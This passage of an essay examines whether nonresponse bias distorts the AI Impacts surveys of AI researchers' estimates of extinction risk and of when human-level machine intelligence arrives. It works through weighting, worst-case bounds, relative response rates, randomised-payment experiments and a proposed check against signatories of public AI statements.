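| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | Responded at 69% of the base rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | Responded at 84% of the base rate | Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier and had a median extinction risk of 10% |

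These figures imply that the first three groups each had a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% overall. But the imbalances give critics little support. Industry researchers and highly cited authors gave much the same answers as everyone else, and women were only about a tenth of the people invited. More responses from Asia would have led to earlier HLMI forecasts and higher estimates of extinction risk, so the shortage of Asian responses biased the results in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect.

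Length of experience is the one trait that supports the critics. Overall, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the share was 54% among those with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more and 48% among those with twenty or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. But the most experienced researchers had a median below 5%, and the 2016 comparison suggests that people with more years in the field respond less often. The survey may therefore slightly overstate concern. The effect is probably small, since the share among those with twenty or more years was only 10 points below the overall figure.

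These comparisons include only the opinions of people who responded. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the 2016 paper, where they ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not from unmeasured ones.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". For a question about the timing of HLMI, 7.6% chose that answer, almost the same as the 8% in 2016. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the sample does not contain a large proportion of people for whom AI's future is an ideological issue.

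In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. She accepts that these people are probably overrepresented, and says that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But if they make up no more than a tenth of the sample, they can have only a limited effect on its median. The figure is less useful as a limit on the share of respondents with strong views, because some of them may have chosen the next answer down, "a lot", which 31% of respondents chose in 2016 about the timing of HLMI.

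AI Impacts' best argument is that respondents who had thought little about AI risk gave the same median probability of extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents said they had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because they were worried about AI risk, so an excess of worried enthusiasts did not create the 5% median.

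This addresses only half of the critics' case. Leaving out enthusiasts does not add the sceptics who never responded, some of whom may have thought little about the subject because they find it silly. The respondents who had thought little about it still chose to take the survey. Equal medians can also hide real differences, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51% of one group and 65% of another answer 5% or more, both groups can have a median of exactly 5%.

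Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9%, so more engaged respondents were more worried. If engaged people are also more likely to respond, the covariance in the bias formula is positive and the survey overstates average concern. The size of the overstatement depends on how engaged the nonrespondents are, which AI Impacts did not measure.

Other answers suggest that many people who doubt the risks took part. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. When AI Impacts asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. A sample of mainly alarmed researchers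 would be unlikely to give these answers, although sceptics could still be underrepresented.

### Reasons for declining and the 2024 survey

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take the survey a link where they could explain why. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, only 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

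Grace says these answers suggest that something like 10% of nonrespondents could have declined because of their opinions. She thinks this is unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small even if it were true. A rough calculation supports this. If a tenth of the 2023 nonrespondents would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the rest resemble the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

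The 10% figure is the weak point. Even if the 12 were a random sample, two out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 48%. They weren't a random sample, since they volunteered an explanation when almost nobody else did. Grace also points out that an answer such as "don't have time" can hide an opinion, because the person might have found the time if they had been more concerned.

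AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey had 43% fewer respondents than the 2023 one. If "tens of thousands" in the FAQ means at least 20,000 invitations, the response rate was 8% or less, roughly half the 2023 rate. That would allow a larger bias and make a new comparison with nonrespondents more valuable.

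## How much bias it would take to change the results

Both sides accept that researchers' opinions could affect who answers, but they disagree about how strongly, and nobody has measured the effect. The calculations below show how strong it would have to be to change the published results. They use the 2023 figures and are approximate because some of those figures are rounded. Neither Grace and colleagues nor their critics have published these calculations, apart from one estimate from the forum.

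### Weighting

In the forum thread under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the commenter JoshuaBlake wanted to see someone try weighting but expected from the published breakdowns that it would have only small effects, and the arithmetic supports that expectation.

Region matters most for the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues break down 1,609 forecasts by where people had been undergraduates, and 624 of them (39%) came from people who had studied in Asia. This group responded at 84% of the overall rate, so its share of everyone invited was about 39 / 0.84, or 46%. Weighting would therefore raise its share by about 7 points. Since its members expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, the combined date would move by roughly 0.07 × 11 = 0.8 years, from 2047 to 2046. (This treats the combined date as an average of dates. It is really the point where an average of probability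 curves crosses 50%, but the difference should be small for a shift of this size.)

Weighting by sector does not change the median risk. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%, so at least half of each group answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. The same is true of any mixture of the two groups, so the median is 5% however much weight industry gets.

Giving more weight to women and experienced researchers could in principle lower the figures. Suppose women were 10% of those invited, and none of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Restoring women to that share of the sample would lower the proportion of people who gave at least a 5% chance from 58% to 56%. On the even more extreme assumption that everyone invited would have answered like the respondents with ten or more years in their field, the proportion would be 51%, and the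 median would still be 5%.

All of this assumes that respondents resemble the nonrespondents who share their recorded traits. Weighting counts each Asian respondent as about 1.2 people to stand in for Asians who didn't answer. If worried people were more likely to respond, in Asia as elsewhere, then the Asian respondents are more worried than Asian researchers as a whole, and giving them more weight doesn't correct that bias. This is the missing-not-at-random case described earlier.

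Weighting can make a survey's estimates less accurate, as it did in a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines this survey, which Statistics Norway sent to a random sample of adults. Around 47% took part. The agency could link everyone invited to official records of earnings and employment, so the researchers knew the true answers for people who had not responded. Among people offered the largest incentives, the survey overstated the rate of job loss by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 points after weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling.

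### Worst-case bounds

The opposite approach assumes nothing about the nonrespondents. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. With a response rate of 15%, those people were 0.15 × 57.8% = 8.7% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to about 94%, if all of them would have.

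These bounds are too wide to settle much, but the lower one is useful. It corresponds to the more than 1,500 researchers who gave that answer, a number that doesn't depend on what nonrespondents think. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that one purpose of the survey is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about the risk to humanity's existence. The lower bound refutes that claim, though it is far too low to show what most researchers think.

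For HLMI the bounds are even less useful. The combined forecast averages respondents' probabilities that HLMI will be feasible by a given year, and that average reaches 50% in 2047. If every nonrespondent thought HLMI impossible, the average including them could never exceed 15%, so it would never reach 50%.

The median risk would fall below 5% only if fewer than half of everyone contacted would give at least 5%. For that to happen, the share among nonrespondents would have to be below (50 − 8.7) / 0.85, or 48.6%, which is only about 9 points lower than the share among respondents. The HLMI date is harder to change meaningfully. To push it back by ten years, nonrespondents would have to expect HLMI about 12 years later than respondents did (10 / 0.85). Nonrespondents could differ by that much, but question wording made a larger difference. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would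 be 50% likely gave a combined forecast of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave one of 34.

Researchers sometimes narrow worst-case bounds by adding an assumption, for instance that nonrespondents differ from respondents in a particular direction. Without such an assumption, Dutz and colleagues' bounds for employment before the lockdown ran from 30% to 83%, and the true figure was 57%. When they assumed the direction that their data seemed to imply, the bounds became narrower but excluded the true figure for all six outcomes they checked.

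### The relative response rate

Critics say that worried researchers were likelier to answer, so the natural quantity to vary is how many times likelier. Suppose a share $s$ of everyone invited holds a view. People without the view answer with probability $q$, and people with it answer with probability $rq$, where $r$ is the relative response rate. Then the survey gets answers from holders and others in the ratio $srq$ to $(1-s)q$. The $q$ cancels, and if $o$ is the share of respondents who hold the view,

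$$\frac{o}{1-o} = r \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{o}{1-o}$$

The true odds are the observed odds divided by the relative response rate, so the calculation doesn't require the overall response rate. In the invented survey from the first section, the observed odds were 63 to 98, or 0.643. Dividing by the relative response rate of 1.5 gives odds of 0.429, which corresponds to the correct share of 30%.

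In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the observed odds were 57.8 / 42.2 = 1.37. If the true share were 50%, the true odds would be 1, and a relative response rate of 1.37 would account for the difference. With any higher rate, the true median would be below 5%. If the true share were 25%, the true odds would be one to three, and the relative response rate would have to be 1.37 × 3, or about 4.1.

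| Relative response rate | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people answer less) | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 34% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |
| 4.1 | 25% | 13% |

Each column compares people at or above its own threshold with everyone below it, so the true rates may differ between the two columns.

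A relative response rate of 1.37 is a modest difference. At an overall response rate of 15%, it means that 17% of the more worried group answered and 13% of the rest. Grace and colleagues conclude that a majority of AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. If "nontrivial" means at least 5%, a difference of that size is enough to eliminate the majority. Even less bias would change the 10% median from the question about humans losing control of advanced AI. Only 51% of the people who got that question answered 10% or more, so a relative response rate of 1.04 would bring the share down to half.

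It seems less plausible that the more worried group responded at 4.1 times the rate of everyone else. That would mean 35% of the more worried group answered, compared with only 8% of everyone else, even though the email mentioned only the future of AI progress.

### The forum's estimate

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation in reply to lilly's criticisms under Grace's post. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, he estimated, the true figure would be about 20% (the formula gives 18%). He called an effect of that size "implausibly large" and said even a factor of two would surprise him, because the invitation was only indirectly related to opinions about risk.

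He also mentioned the "piranha problem", an argument from statistics that an outcome can't have many large and independent causes, because their effects would interfere with one another. If a loosely related opinion could double someone's chance of answering the survey, dozens of other traits presumably could too, and they can't all have effects that big.

Christiano guessed a factor of about 1.5, the size of the largest differences between demographic groups. He therefore thought the 40% might really be 30% or 50%, and the formula gives about the same figures.

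Christiano meant this as a defence of the survey, and for the 40% figure it is a good one. But 1.5 is more than 1.37, so if the selection he considered ordinary ran in the direction critics suspect, 48% of researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the published median would be too high. The error would probably be modest, with a true median of perhaps 3% instead of 5%, and almost three in ten researchers would still give such an outcome at least a 10% chance. He also argued that a change from 40% to 20% would be comparable to other sources of error in the survey, which seems fair given how much the wording of the HLMI question matters.

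A factor of 1.5 is a guess. It comes from demographic differences that have straightforward explanations, such as $50 being worth more to a student than to an engineer in industry. Opinion might have a stronger or weaker effect than money on who responds.

An older result gives a rough check. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 24% responded, compared with 20% of their main group. Suppose opinion had the same effect on response in both surveys, and that 58% of the 2016 respondents were in the more worried group. If more worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others, 20 to 21% of the 2016 respondents should have answered Zhang and colleagues. If they were 4.1 times as likely, about 31% should have. The actual 24% is closer to the first prediction, but the second would also fit if about a quarter of the old email addresses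 had stopped working.

The number of people who opened the 2023 survey and left also limits how much bias could have arisen at that stage. If all 492 of them would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5% among everyone who opened it would be 49%. The relative response rate would be 1.42, because all of the more worried openers would have answered and only 70% of the others would have. If three quarters of the 492 would have answered below 5%, the rate would be 1.22. Rates for successive stages multiply, so a total of 4.1 would require a factor of at least 2.9 from the earlier stage, when people decided whether to open the survey and had not seen any questions.

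### What randomised payments can reveal

None of these calculations measures the relative response rate. Randomizing payments comes closer to measuring it, and the Norwegian survey shows how that method works and how it can mislead.

Statistics Norway randomly offered people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for taking part in a survey. The response rate was 45.7% among people offered no chance of winning and 51.6% among those offered a 7 or 10% chance. In the first group, 7.5% of respondents had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% in the second. This difference in applications is direct evidence of nonresponse bias, and a researcher could have found it without official records.

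The same numbers can be used to estimate how many of the extra respondents had applied for benefits. In the unpaid group, 0.457 × 7.5% = 3.4% of everyone invited both took part and reported applying. In the high-payment group, it was 0.516 × 10.4% = 5.4%. The payment therefore brought in 5.9 more people per hundred invited, about 2 of whom reported applying. That is roughly a third of the extra respondents (Dutz and colleagues put it at 32%), compared with 7.5% of the people who took part without payment.

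In Norway, the people who refused even when offered money did not continue the trend from unpaid to paid respondents. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job, compared with 63% of the unpaid respondents and 68% of those in the high-payment group, so paying people made the bias worse. Two standard statistical models extended the trend to everyone who had refused and estimated employment at 77% and 83%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected survey.

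Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of nonrespondent. People who saw the invitation but decided the survey wasn't worth their time tended to be employed. Those who never noticed the invitation tended to have weaker ties to the job market. Payments brought in the first kind and reminders brought in the second, so payments and reminders changed the sample in opposite directions. A model that allowed for both kinds gave estimates closer to the truth.

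The AI Impacts surveys probably have both kinds too. Margaret Mitchell, who ignores requests from strangers, is close to the second. Thomas Dietterich read the questions and refused because he objected to them, and neither a reminder nor $50 is likely to change his mind. Researchers would learn little about people like him from a payment experiment.

Similar experiments on academics have already taken place. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) describes a survey in which professors at 158 American institutions were randomly assigned reminders and either no incentive, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports an email survey of researchers in which 1.9% answered with no incentive or reminder, and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. Both papers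 apply a correction devised by the economist James Heckman. It estimates how the randomly assigned incentives affect each person's chance of responding, then checks whether that chance helps to predict their answers. If it does, something unrecorded is probably affecting both whether people respond and how they answer. So the method is feasible even when response rates are far below 15%.

*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a cheaper method, which uses the difference between early and late respondents to estimate how people who never responded would have answered. AI Impacts sent at least four reminders in 2023 and could try this without a new survey. In Norway, late respondents differed from early ones in the same direction as nonrespondents did. But the method accounts better for people who were slow to notice the email than for people who disliked the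 survey, and critics worry mainly about the second group.

### The pilot groups and a larger experiment

AI Impacts also has a small payment experiment in the two pilot groups of about 1,000 people. A comparison could use only answers that arrived before the organisers extended the $50 offer to the unpaid group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 unpaid and 140 paid people had answered by then, and that 52 of the unpaid (65%) and 77 of the paid (55%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The paid group would then have 60 more respondents, and 25 more who gave at least 5%, which is 42% of the extra respondents. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error on the 42% is about 25 points either way, and the gap between the two groups could easily be chance, even though it would appear to support the critics. The pilot could detect only a very strong link between people's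 opinions and whether they responded.

A larger experiment would do better, though perhaps by less than its supporters hope. lilly, Christiano and AI Impacts have all supported offering some people more money. Suppose 4,000 people get the usual offer and 15% answer, another 4,000 get a much larger offer and 25% answer, and the extra respondents resemble the average nonrespondent. The Norwegian results show that this last assumption is optimistic.

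If the true relative response rate is 4.1, the share giving at least 5% would be 58% in the first group and about 42% in the second, a difference that would be easy to detect. If the rate is 1.37, the shares would be 58% and 54%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points on the difference. Even splitting all 18,459 working addresses between the two offers would only reduce that margin to a little over 3 points. A payment experiment could therefore determine whether the survey is badly wrong, but it would be hard to tell from the results whether the true median is just above or just below 5%.

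### Did people who signed public statements answer more often?

Another test, which needs no new survey, would be to match the invitation list against the signatories of public statements about AI and see whether signatories responded more often than other invitees. In 2023, before the survey went out, many researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, or both. Grace and colleagues mention both as part of the background to the survey, but do not report checking who had signed. Unlike citations or region, a signature is evidence of opinion, and it is available for people who never responded. The organisers would need their record of who took part, but not anyone's answers.

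The test could work with fairly few signatories. If 300 of the people invited had signed, about 45 of them would have responded at the normal rate of 15%, and chance would rarely move that number below 33 or above 57. If signatories responded at 1.37 times the normal rate, about 62 would have done so. With only 100 signatories, the same difference in response rate would be hard to tell from chance.

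If signatories and other researchers responded at equal rates, that would weaken the critics' case, since signatories are among the researchers most likely to care about the topic and recognise the organisers. A higher rate among signatories would be harder to interpret. People who sign open letters may be more willing to answer surveys on any subject, and signatories are presumably more worried than a typical researcher who answers 5%, so their relative response rate would probably overstate the one that matters for the median. Comparing them with researchers who signed public letters on unrelated subjects would help to account for a general willingness to take part. It would also help to check the response rate of researchers who had publicly dismissed the risk, which should be below average if the critics are right.
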